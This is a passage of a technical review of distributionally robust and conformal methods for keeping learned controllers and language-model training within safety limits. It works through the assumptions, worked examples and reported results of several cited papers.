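V is the worst-case expected cost from a state onward, and the average transport cost of g is at most ε. The agent collects data in the unaltered environment and applies g only when it updates its cost estimates, so nobody has to disturb a real robot or build a simulator with adjustable physics.

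The theorem assumes that V has a finite average and takes the higher value wherever it jumps, and that an optimal transport plan exists. The proof shows that the two searches have the same dual problem:

min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λε + E[ max over s′ of ( V(s′) − λ · d(ŝ′, s′) ) ] ].

This has the same form as the power-grid formula of Duan and colleagues, but uses V instead of a loss that is 1 for a large error and 0 otherwise.

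However, the stated assumptions are not quite enough. A distribution can move a small part of a single next state's probability a long way, whereas a function has to move all of it to the same place. Suppose a deterministic model predicts a voltage of 3.55 V, d is the difference in volts, and the radius is 0.002 V. Let V be 1 at 3.6 V or above and 0 below. A distribution in the set can place 4% of its probability at 3.6 V, so the worst-case expected cost is 0.04. A function can raise the predicted voltage only to 3.552 V, where the cost is zero.

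The problem disappears if the training environment spreads its next states over a continuous range. Queeney and colleagues used deterministic simulators, so the problem could have affected their tests. Their squared cost makes it less serious, because a jump ten times as large uses a hundred times as much of the budget.

The implementation also departs from the theorem, which gives each state and action its own transport budget. One neural network chooses the percentage by which to change each coordinate's movement, and a second does the same for the worst-case reward, but the networks share one budget across all stored steps. Queeney and colleagues set the typical change to 2% and cap each change at 4%, so the networks can make larger changes in the states where they do most harm. They point out that exceeding the budget only makes the agent more robust. Overlooking the most harmful change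 is more dangerous, because the agent then underestimates its worst-case cost.

### Tests on altered robots

Queeney and colleagues tested the method on five tasks with three simulated systems: a pole on a cart, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. They trained each policy for a million steps with each of five random seeds. Each run lasted 1,000 steps and had a budget of 100 steps that violated the constraint, so a policy could violate it in 10% of steps and still count as safe, compared with 2% in DrQ's main study.

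They then changed the pole's length by up to 25%, the walker's torso length by up to 67%, and the four-legged robot's torso density by up to 50%. The costs and rewards below are relative to standard safe reinforcement learning.

| Training method | Safe test cases | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe reinforcement learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Optimal Transport Perturbations | 87% | 0.34 | 1.06 |
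| Adversary takes over 10% of the time | 88% | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Simulators that vary the tested property | 76% | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| Simulators that vary a different property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The adversary led to safe results in slightly more cases than the perturbations did, but it interfered with the robot during training and caused the highest training costs of any method. The last two rows show how much can depend on the designer's guess about what will change. Training on varied simulators worked fairly well when the simulators differed in the same property as the tests, but hardly helped when they differed in another one.

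These results are good evidence that the perturbations make policies safer, but they don't test the guarantee for every environment in the set. Queeney and colleagues did not check which of the altered robots were in the set, and they did not expect the policies to be safe in every test. The movements of a walker with a torso two-thirds longer may well differ from the original's by far more than 2%. In a deterministic simulator, an experimenter could check whether an altered robot is in the set by putting it and the original in the same state, applying the same action and comparing the next states. Without this check, it is unclear whether the 13% of unsafe cases were outside the set or whether training failed to find the worst case.

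### Barrier functions

Queeney and colleagues note that a limit on expected total cost doesn't suit systems that must avoid certain states altogether, and suggest combining their method with techniques from control theory. *Distributionally Safe Reinforcement Learning under Model Uncertainty* (Chriat and Sun, 2023) combines one such technique, the barrier function, with a Wasserstein set.

A barrier function h is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The controller may let h fall at a rate of at most κh, so the system has to slow down as it approaches the boundary. If h is a car's distance from an obstacle and κ is 0.5 per second, the car may approach at up to 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away, but only at up to 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away.

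Chriat and Sun consider systems that move according to

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + ω,

where u is the control and ω is a random disturbance. The barrier condition is H ≥ 0, with

H = ∇h · ( f(x) + g(x)u + ω ) + κh.

The constraint requires the average of H to be at least zero for every distribution of ω within a chosen Wasserstein distance ρ of a nominal distribution. A learned policy proposes a control, and a quadratic program finds the closest control that meets the constraint. Such a program minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints, which a computer can do quickly.

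The designer must know f and g and have samples from the nominal distribution. The support of the disturbances must be closed and convex, like an interval that includes its endpoints, but it doesn't have to be bounded. If the disturbance can only be 0 or 1, the designer can use the whole interval between them. This adds possible disturbances, so it can make the controller more cautious but never less.

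The constraint limits only the average effect of the disturbance, so it treats a rare strong push like a constant weak one. Chriat and Sun say their framework could also use a chance constraint, but do not develop this version.

### When the search misses the worst case

Chriat and Sun avoid a search over distributions at every step by splitting the problem in two. During an episode, the quadratic program uses the average of H over sampled disturbances. After the episode, gradient ascent moves ω in the direction that reduces the agent's reward the most, and a projection keeps it within the permitted range. In the printed algorithm, the quadratic program keeps using the original samples, although the updated ω is presumably meant to replace them.

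The safety bound is guaranteed only if the search finds the lowest average of H in the set. A search that stops early finds a higher average, so the constraint can appear to hold when it doesn't. The perturbation networks of Queeney and colleagues search for the worst case directly, so their errors also understate the risk. With the power-grid formula, stopping the search early only makes the margin wider than necessary, because every value of λ gives a valid upper bound.

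Chriat and Sun's search also has the wrong target, because it looks for the disturbance that reduces reward the most instead of the most dangerous one. They argue that the two should be the same, since a disturbance that makes the safety constraint harder to meet lowers the achievable reward. But a headwind may reduce a car's reward more than a crosswind that pushes it into a wall. The search also looks for a single disturbance for the whole episode, even though the most dangerous direction changes as the car passes an obstacle.

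For this constraint, the designer does not need a search at all. H is linear in ω, so the worst distribution pushes every sample a distance ρ in the direction that lowers h fastest. With the ordinary Wasserstein distance, the constraint becomes

average of H over the nominal distribution − ρ · ‖∇h‖ ≥ 0,

which the quadratic program can use directly. If the support rules out some of these pushes, the constraint is still valid but more cautious than necessary. In the car example, ‖∇h‖ is 1. With ρ = 0.5 metres per second and a nominal disturbance that averages zero, the permitted approach speed at 10 metres falls from 5 to 4.5 metres per second, and at 1 metre the car may not approach any further. Chriat and Sun do not use this shortcut.

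They tested their method on two simulated cars and a quadcopter that had to land inside a cone. In their plots, the cars trained without disturbances violate the safety constraint, while the cars trained with the new method go around the obstacle at a safe distance. They report no violation rates, so the plots don't show how reliable the method is.

### Language models and shifting preferences

Robot designers can estimate how much a pole or torso might vary. Choosing a radius is much harder for human preferences, which developers use to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. With either method,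 the model's users may have different preferences from the people who made the comparisons.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called Wasserstein DPO. Each data point consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. The method minimises the highest average training loss over all distributions of such data within a radius ρ.

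Their theorem bounds an estimation error. Let θ be the parameters that the method would find if it knew the distribution behind the data, and θₙ those it finds from n comparisons. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

‖θₙ − θ‖² ≤ (K/(γλ)) · √( 8 ln(2/δ) / n ).

The distance itself therefore shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. Ordinary DPO needs only four times as many.

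The theorem assumes that the comparisons are i.i.d. and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their hidden rewards. It also assumes a log-linear policy, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of known features plus a constant that depends on the prompt. Xu and colleagues say their analysis extends to smooth neural networks.

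They also assume that the two responses differ enough in every combination of features under every distribution in the set, where λ measures how much they differ. This assumption limits the radius, because a large enough set contains distributions in which the responses never differ in some feature.

The constants K and γ depend on a training parameter and on the maximum length of the parameter vector. If that training parameter and the maximum length are both 1, λ is 0.1 and δ is 0.02, the theorem needs about 12 million comparisons to give an informative bound. With fewer, the bound is more than 2, which excludes nothing because no two permitted parameter vectors are more than 2 apart.

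The radius affects the bound only through λ. The theorem describes how well the method finds the best parameters for the chosen set, even if that set is far too small to include the users' preferences. It also doesn't bound the probability of unsafe output, because the loss measures how the model ranks recorded responses from an earlier version of the model. A bound on that probability would need a loss that is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, applied to the trained model's own responses.

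In practice, Xu and colleagues replace the worst-case loss with the ordinary loss plus a penalty for how much that loss changes when the data change slightly. They tune the penalty's weight by hand, using values from 50 to 100 in a small test with GPT-2 and 0.005 or 0.01 with newer models. Such values are hard to interpret as a distance between real populations.

One test compared Wasserstein DPO with ordinary DPO on six benchmarks, using a LLaMA model with about 3 billion parameters. Wasserstein DPO raised the score for following instructions from 0.55 to 0.62, but lowered the mathematics score from 0.08 to 0.06. The other four scores changed by at most 0.01. A version based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence scored higher than either method on instructions (0.74) and mathematics (0.19). None of the six benchmarks measures how often a model produces harmful output.

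### Faster learning at the cost of coverage

*DRO-REBEL* (Sahu and Wells, 2025) applies the same idea to a different method, REBEL, which trains a language model so that the changes in its responses' probabilities match the differences in their rewards. DRO-REBEL minimises the worst average squared error of this match over an ambiguity set. The theory again bounds the distance between the parameters learned from n data points and the ideal parameters for the chosen set. It assumes i.i.d. data, the same kind of log-linear policy and sufficiently varied comparisons, and also that rewards are a weighted sum of known features.

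Sahu and Wells prove that the error can shrink like n^(−1/2), as fast as without an ambiguity set, for both DRO-REBEL and Wasserstein DPO. This requires the Wasserstein radius to shrink like 1/n. The distance between the data and the true distribution generally shrinks more slowly, so the ambiguity set eventually becomes too small to contain the true distribution. They acknowledge this, and say that with such a small radius the method behaves almost like ordinary training. In their introduction, they say an error of order n^(−1/4) is proven to be unavoidable if the set is to contain the true distribution, but later they only hypothesise that no faster rate is possible.

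Sahu and Wells illustrate the trade-off with a simulation of 15 groups of people whose shares of the population are uncertain. It uses the chi-squared divergence, which compares the groups' shares directly, instead of the Wasserstein distance. They compare radii that shrink like 1/n, which is slow enough to maintain coverage here, with radii that shrink like 1/n². The approximation behind their radii implies that a 1/n² radius giving 95% coverage with 100 data points would give only about 0.02% with 1,000. In the simulation, the faster-shrinking radii gave smaller estimation errors but lost coverage, as the theory predicts.

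Sahu and Wells used a simulation because nobody knows the true distribution for a full language model, and coverage can't be checked without it. Calculating a Wasserstein radius that guarantees coverage is also impractical, because in high dimensions the radius shrinks very slowly as the number of comparisons, n, grows. They cite studies of neural networks that found between 30 and 150 dimensions. Even with 30, halving the radius would take about a billion times as many comparisons. They suggest smoothed versions of the Wasserstein distance, for which the radius can shrink like n^(−1/2) in any dimension.

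As with Wasserstein DPO, a small estimation error doesn't make unsafe output rare. If the reward model gives a harmful response a high score, DRO-REBEL may learn to match that score accurately.

### Regret under a mistaken reward

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, focus on errors in the reward model. If a language model trains against a learned reward for long enough, the reward can keep rising while the responses get worse. Their ambiguity set therefore contains alternative rewards instead of alternative data. For each prompt, the average rewards of all responses may differ from the learned ones by a total of at most δ, which the designer chooses.

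A standard robust method would maximise the worst-case reward. Wang and colleagues instead minimise the worst-case regret, which is the difference between the reward of the best policy and that of the chosen one, both calculated with the same alternative reward. If the policy gives response i a probability of πᵢ and its learned reward is rᵢ, the worst-case regret for a prompt is

δ + max over i of (rᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σ πᵢrᵢ.

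The worst alternative adds the whole amount δ to a single response, one with a high learned reward that the policy rarely chooses.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with learned rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, and δ is 0.5. A policy that always picks the first has a worst-case regret of 0.3, because the second response might really be worth 1.3. The worst-case regret is smallest, at 0.21, if the policy picks the first response 70% of the time. Maximising the worst-case reward would instead give each response a 50% chance, even though the first has the higher learned reward.

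This result doesn't require independent samples, but it assumes the policy can set its probabilities separately for every prompt. A real language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so Wang and colleagues treat the result as an approximation. Their training algorithm estimates the maximum in the formula from a sample of responses, which may not include the response that attains it. The value of δ can change during training, depending on how far the model has moved from its starting point.

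In their main experiment, they measured quality with a separate "gold" reward. Their method reached 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two common training algorithms. Maximising the worst-case reward reached only 0.79, so the choice between reward and regret made a large difference. These are all peak values during training, and a developer without the gold reward would not know when to stop.

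Low regret doesn't mean harmful responses are rare either. Suppose the second response in the example is harmful, but the reward model still gives it 0.8. A policy that maximises the learned reward never chooses it, whereas the policy with the lowest worst-case regret chooses it 30% of the time. If the designer increases δ to 2 to allow for larger errors, this rises to 45%.

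## Margins calibrated on held-out data

A designer can set a single margin without estimating the whole error distribution. A simpler rule is to stop training the model, record N new residuals and use the largest as the margin. If the residuals are i.i.d., this rule needs neither a radius nor a known support.

### The largest of 194 residuals

The largest residual is too small a margin if new errors exceed it more than 2% of the time. This can happen only if all N residuals came from the lower 98% of the error distribution, which has a probability of at most 0.98ᴺ, or 1.99% for N = 194. With 194 residuals, we can therefore be 98% confident that errors exceed the margin at most 2% of the time. DrQ's calculation in volts gives the same guarantee, but needs about 100 times as many residuals before its margin can fall below D.

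Suppose again that the error is 0.3 V in 3% of steps and zero otherwise. A record of 194 residuals has a 99.7% chance of including at least one 0.3 V error, and the margin is then 0.3 V. The designer doesn't have to guess the maximum error, so a wrong guess of 0.2 V can't limit the margin. The rule also uses signed residuals, so overestimates of the danger don't widen the margin.

The designer can make the residuals independent by taking one from each charging run, at a randomly chosen step. This requires 194 runs, or about 19 hours of charging, compared with 79 days for 19,560 runs.

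With 20 residuals, setting the margin to the largest one gives just 33% confidence. With 290, the designer can use the second largest and still have 98% confidence. With 3,500, the designer can ignore the 50 largest, so a few extreme errors no longer determine the margin.

The residuals must come from steps the model was not fitted to, and the model must not change afterwards, but DrQ refits H after every episode. For 98% confidence in all 24 margins of the main study, each margin would need 351 new residuals, or 8,424 in total. The study has only about 3,500 steps, and these are neither independent nor held out.

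### What the larger sample buys

A Wasserstein set can protect against some distribution shift. If every recorded residual is 0.01 V, the ranking rule gives a margin of 0.01 V. If ageing then raises every error by 0.001 V, every error exceeds that margin. With a radius of 0.001 V and η = 0.02, the Wasserstein margin is 0.06 V, which still covers the errors.

But a designer can add protection against shift to a ranked margin. Using the largest of 390 residuals as the margin limits violations to 1% with 98% confidence. If the designer widens this margin by 0.1 V, then by the earlier bound for a shift of size δ, any shift of up to 0.001 V adds at most 0.001/0.1, or 1%, to the violation rate, so the total stays within 2%. The extra 0.1 V is twice what the same shift adds to a Wasserstein margin (0.05 V), but the ranked method needs far less data.

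A Wasserstein set can also be used for many constraints. In the planner by Gracia and colleagues, a feedback controller keeps the robot near a planned path, and the distribution of its deviations doesn't depend on the path. The designer therefore learns one sequence of ambiguity sets in advance, and the planner moves it along each candidate path. The same sets work for obstacles of any shape and number.

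Separate ranked margins also need little data when the designer knows the constraints in advance. Setting 100 of them with a joint confidence of 98% takes 422 residuals per constraint. The Wasserstein set has a clearer advantage when a planner creates new constraints as it searches. This advantage requires more data, which may be why earlier planners of this type, according to Gracia and colleagues, used a tuned radius instead of one calculated to guarantee coverage.

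### Split conformal calibration

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use the ranking of past errors to set limits on new ones. Vladimir Vovk and several collaborators developed it in the early 2000s. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, describe its simplest version, split conformal prediction, for errors in both directions. For the battery's upper voltage limit, the procedure is:

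1. Divide the data into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the model to the training set and then leave it unchanged.
3. Compute the n residuals on the calibration set and sort them from smallest to largest.
4. Use the residual at position (1 − η)(n + 1), rounded up, as the margin.

Suppose η is 0.2 and the nine calibration residuals, in millivolts, are −4, −1, 0, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and 30. Since 0.8 × 10 = 8, the margin is the eighth-smallest residual, 12 millivolts. A new residual is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the margin only if it takes ninth or tenth place, so the probability is 20%.

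At η = 0.02, the method needs only 49 residuals. With fewer, the required position is past the end of the list and the margin is infinite. But the 2% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer could have drawn, and there is no separate confidence level. If the errors have a continuous distribution, 37% of calibration sets with 49 residuals give a margin that errors exceed more than 2% of the time. The earlier rule, which uses 194 residuals, reduces this share to 2%.

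The guarantee requires the residuals to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the same values is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though the cards are not independent. Consecutive errors from a charging run are generally not exchangeable, because the cell's state changes during the run.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) applies split conformal calibration to a robot that could spill the contents of a bottle. A fallback controller should take over whenever the usual policy is about to cause a spill. The threshold for switching comes from the actions that caused spills in recorded runs. Such a threshold can limit the share of dangerous actions the system misses, but the designer needs a collection of past failures, and future dangerous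 actions must resemble the recorded ones.

### Calibrating the radius

Guo applies the same ranking to the radius of an ambiguity set. Each calibration point is a complete problem, such as a simulated battery with its own resistance and residuals. For each problem, the designer computes the true Wasserstein distance between the error distribution and the centre of the ambiguity set. A model predicts this distance from features such as the sample size, and the designer ranks the amounts by which the true distances exceed the predictions.

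For 98% confidence with T calibration problems, the new radius is the model's prediction plus the kth smallest excess, where k is 0.98(T + 1) rounded up. This radius is large enough with a probability of at least 98% if the new problem and the calibration problems are exchangeable. The guarantee doesn't require independent residuals within a problem or a known support.

The main obstacle is that the true distance is unknown in a single real environment. Guo therefore requires simulations with known distributions, repeated environments, or a substitute that reliably overestimates the distance. Calibration needs at least 49 problems for 98% confidence and 19 for 95%. A test with real financial data had only 12 problems for a 95% target, so the correct radius was infinite.

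In a simulated stock-ordering problem with a 95% target, the calibrated sets contained the true distribution in 95.5% of 25,000 test cases. The model's uncalibrated radius did equally well, at 95.6%. Coverage varied by group, from 84% to 98%. In simulated investment portfolios, calibration raised coverage from 81% to 95%, as measured by an approximation of the Wasserstein distance, but did not measurably improve the decisions.

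In the stock-ordering problem, calibration could not have improved the decisions, because a larger radius added the same amount to the predicted cost of every order. But a safety margin depends on the radius, so a smaller valid radius would let the battery charge faster. Guo did not test this kind of problem.

Calibration also failed under some shifts. When portfolio returns depended on market conditions, coverage was 95% for conditions within the training range, 76% for unusually high values and 19% when the predictive model was deliberately wrong. In a separate sequence of 1,500 steps with an abrupt change, coverage was 59% with a fixed radius and about 95% with each of two methods designed for changing data, one weighted and one adaptive.

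### More weight for recent errors

Barber and colleagues extend conformal prediction to data that are not exchangeable by giving each residual a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. Recent residuals usually get more weight, and the margin is a quantile of the weighted list. The loss of coverage is at most

Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence changes if residual i and the new residual swap places. The measure is the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the residuals are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of the old and new residuals.

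Suppose the residuals are independent and the probability of any event drifts by at most 0.004 percentage points per step. If the weights shrink by 1% per step of age, the loss of coverage is at most 0.8 percentage points. The designer can therefore calibrate for a violation rate of 1.2% and still guarantee at most 2%. This requires at least 178 residuals, because with fewer the margin is infinite.

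Total variation distance doesn't depend on how far errors move. If 1% of the errors jump from zero, it is 0.01 whether they jump to 0.1 V or 10 V, but the Wasserstein distance is 100 times as large for the 10 V jump. If every error instead rises from 0.01 V to 0.0101 V, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, and the bound guarantees nothing. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.0001 V, which adds 0.005 V to the margin at η = 0.02. Weighted calibration is therefore better suited to rare large jumps, while a Wasserstein radius is better suited to small shifts that affect every error.

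The bound also holds for dependent data, but it can be too loose to be useful. In the earlier process, the error is either 0 or D and repeats with probability 0.95. Swapping the new error with one from 100 steps ago often leaves a single different value in the middle of a long run, which this process rarely produces. The distance dᵢ is therefore nearly one half, so the bound allows coverage to fall by almost 50 percentage points.

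Barber and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on Australian electricity data. The coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below the 90% target for a substantial period, while the weighted version stayed close to it.

### Shifts caused by the agent itself

When an agent changes its policy, it can compute how the probabilities of its own actions change. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use these changes to decide how far a new policy may depart from an old one known to be safe. They cap the new probability of each action at a constant C times its old probability, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1.

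Suppose that the safe policy chooses 20 A in 90% of cases and 30 A in 10%, while a faster policy does the opposite. In the recorded data, 20 A never violates the limit and 30 A violates it 3% of the time, so the faster policy would violate it 2.7% of the time. With C = 2, the probabilities before rescaling are 0.1 for 20 A and 0.2 for 30 A, so the agent chooses 30 A two thirds of the time and violates the limit 2% of the time.

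The method tries increasing values of C and stops before the estimated violation rate exceeds η. This estimate reweights the recorded outcomes by the ratio of new to old probabilities and includes an allowance for the next, unseen outcome. The true violation rate is then at most

η + (1 − η) · s,

if η is below one half. Here s is the average relative change in C when one calibration point is replaced. To keep the rate within 3% at η = 0.02, replacing one point must change C by no more than about 1% on average.

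The outcomes are recorded violations, so the guarantee doesn't depend on TD errors. But the designer needs a safe starting policy that gives some probability to every action the new policy might take. DrQ has no such policy in its first episode. The distribution of situations in which the agent acts must also stay the same, but the battery's next state depends on the current the agent has just chosen. The exact weights require too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them.

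The experiments covered choosing training data and designing sequences that resemble biological molecules. In the sequence task, more than 80% of the unrestricted policy's proposals eventually violated the constraint. The method kept this rate near the chosen limit, and moderate limits also improved the best designs, probably because the policy wasted fewer attempts.

### Adjusting the margin after each error

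Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data arise. Their method adjusts a working error level a, which can start at η. The margin at each step is the (1 − a)-quantile of past residuals, and after the step

new a = a + g · (η − e),

where e is 1 if the residual exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With η = 0.02 and a step size g of 0.005, which Gibbs and Candès use in their experiments, each error lowers a by 0.0049 and each step without one raises it by 0.0001. If a falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite until a recovers.

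Because a can never fall below −g, the number of errors in the first T steps is at most

ηT + 1 + η/g = 0.02T + 5.

In the 3,360 protected steps of DrQ's main study, residuals could therefore exceed the margin at most 72 times. This limit holds even if the residuals depend on each other, the model changes after every episode and the battery ages.

But the method controls only how often the margin is too small in the long run, not when this happens. Suppose every residual is zero for 9,800 steps, or 70 charging runs, so that the level a rises to 1. If the cell then becomes cold and every residual jumps to 0.05 V, the margin stays at zero for about 200 steps, which is longer than a charging run. The margin has still been too small on only 2% of the 10,000 steps, but that low share is irrelevant if a single violation can destroy the battery.

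A designer can prevent such long clusters by capping a at η. The bound of 0.02T + 5 then applies to every period of T steps, so residuals exceed the margin at most seven times in any 140-step run. Even with a very large step size, the bound allows at least one error, because the method reacts only after an error occurs.

The agent also needs a safe action when the margin is infinite. The battery can stop charging, but a moving car may have no safe action. The method counts a step with an infinite margin as a success even if the car crashes, because no residual can exceed that margin.

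*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) develops a version with guarantees for shorter periods. This version doesn't require the size of the shift to be known in advance, and the model may change over time. However, its bound depends on how much the distribution shifts during the period, so it doesn't rule out a cluster of errors after an abrupt change.

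### Applications to safe control

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a similar update for a search that tries different settings while avoiding unsafe ones. The update makes the search more cautious when its violation rate is too high. It counts actual constraint violations instead of prediction errors, so the guarantee concerns the event the designer wants to limit.

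*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the adaptive method to reinforcement learning. Its filter, ACoFi, switches between a task policy for reaching a goal and a learned policy for staying safe. It uses the task policy's action only if that action's learned safety value, minus a margin, is high enough. The residual is the amount by which the learned safety value exceeds a target that is computed one step later and includes the learned value of the next state.

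These residuals are therefore a kind of TD error, and the guarantee applies to the learned safety values, not to true safety. At the discount factor of 0.98 used in the tests, the value error can be up to 50 times the largest residual. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft and do not claim that the learned safe policy is actually safe.

One test used a simulated car with camera images, obstacles and 1,000 steps per run. A filter with a fixed threshold averaged 140 unsafe steps per run. ACoFi averaged 54 with a target error rate of 50%, and 20 with a target of 10%. With the 10% target, the car reached 0.80 goals per run, compared with 1.16 for the fixed threshold and 5.92 for the task policy alone. The study classifies a step as unsafe by its learned safety value, so the unsafe-step counts don't measure how often the car hit an obstacle.

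The theorem limits errors to 10% of all steps in the long run. Huriot and colleagues also state this limit for the task policy's steps alone, but that doesn't follow. In this test, the safe policy acted in 46% of the steps, so if all the errors occurred in the other 54%, the task policy's error rate could be almost 19%.

### Premises removed and kept

The table compares these methods with the Wasserstein certificate. The methods that set a margin also need the constraint to be linear in the error, unless the residual measures the error in the constraint itself.

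| Method | Premises removed or weakened | Premises that remain | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 194 residuals | Known support | Residuals are i.i.d. and measure the relevant error; same distribution in use; one calculation | At most 2% of errors exceed the margin, with 98% confidence |
| Split conformal | Known support; exchangeable residuals instead of i.i.d. | Relevant error; same distribution in use; one calculation | 2% on average over calibration sets |
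| Guo's calibrated radius | Known support for the radius; exchangeable problems instead of i.i.d. residuals | Relevant error; same distribution in use; one calculation; known or overestimated distances in past problems | The set contains the true distribution with the chosen probability |
| Weighted conformal | Known support; i.i.d. residuals; same distribution in use | Relevant error; one calculation; a limit on the shift | 2% on average, plus a loss that depends on the shift |
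| Conformal policy control | Known support; TD errors as residuals; same policy in use | Safe starting policy; known action probabilities; stable situations | Average violation rate near the limit |
| Adaptive conformal | Known support; i.i.d. residuals; same distribution in use; one calculation | Relevant error, observed soon after each step | Long-run share of errors only |
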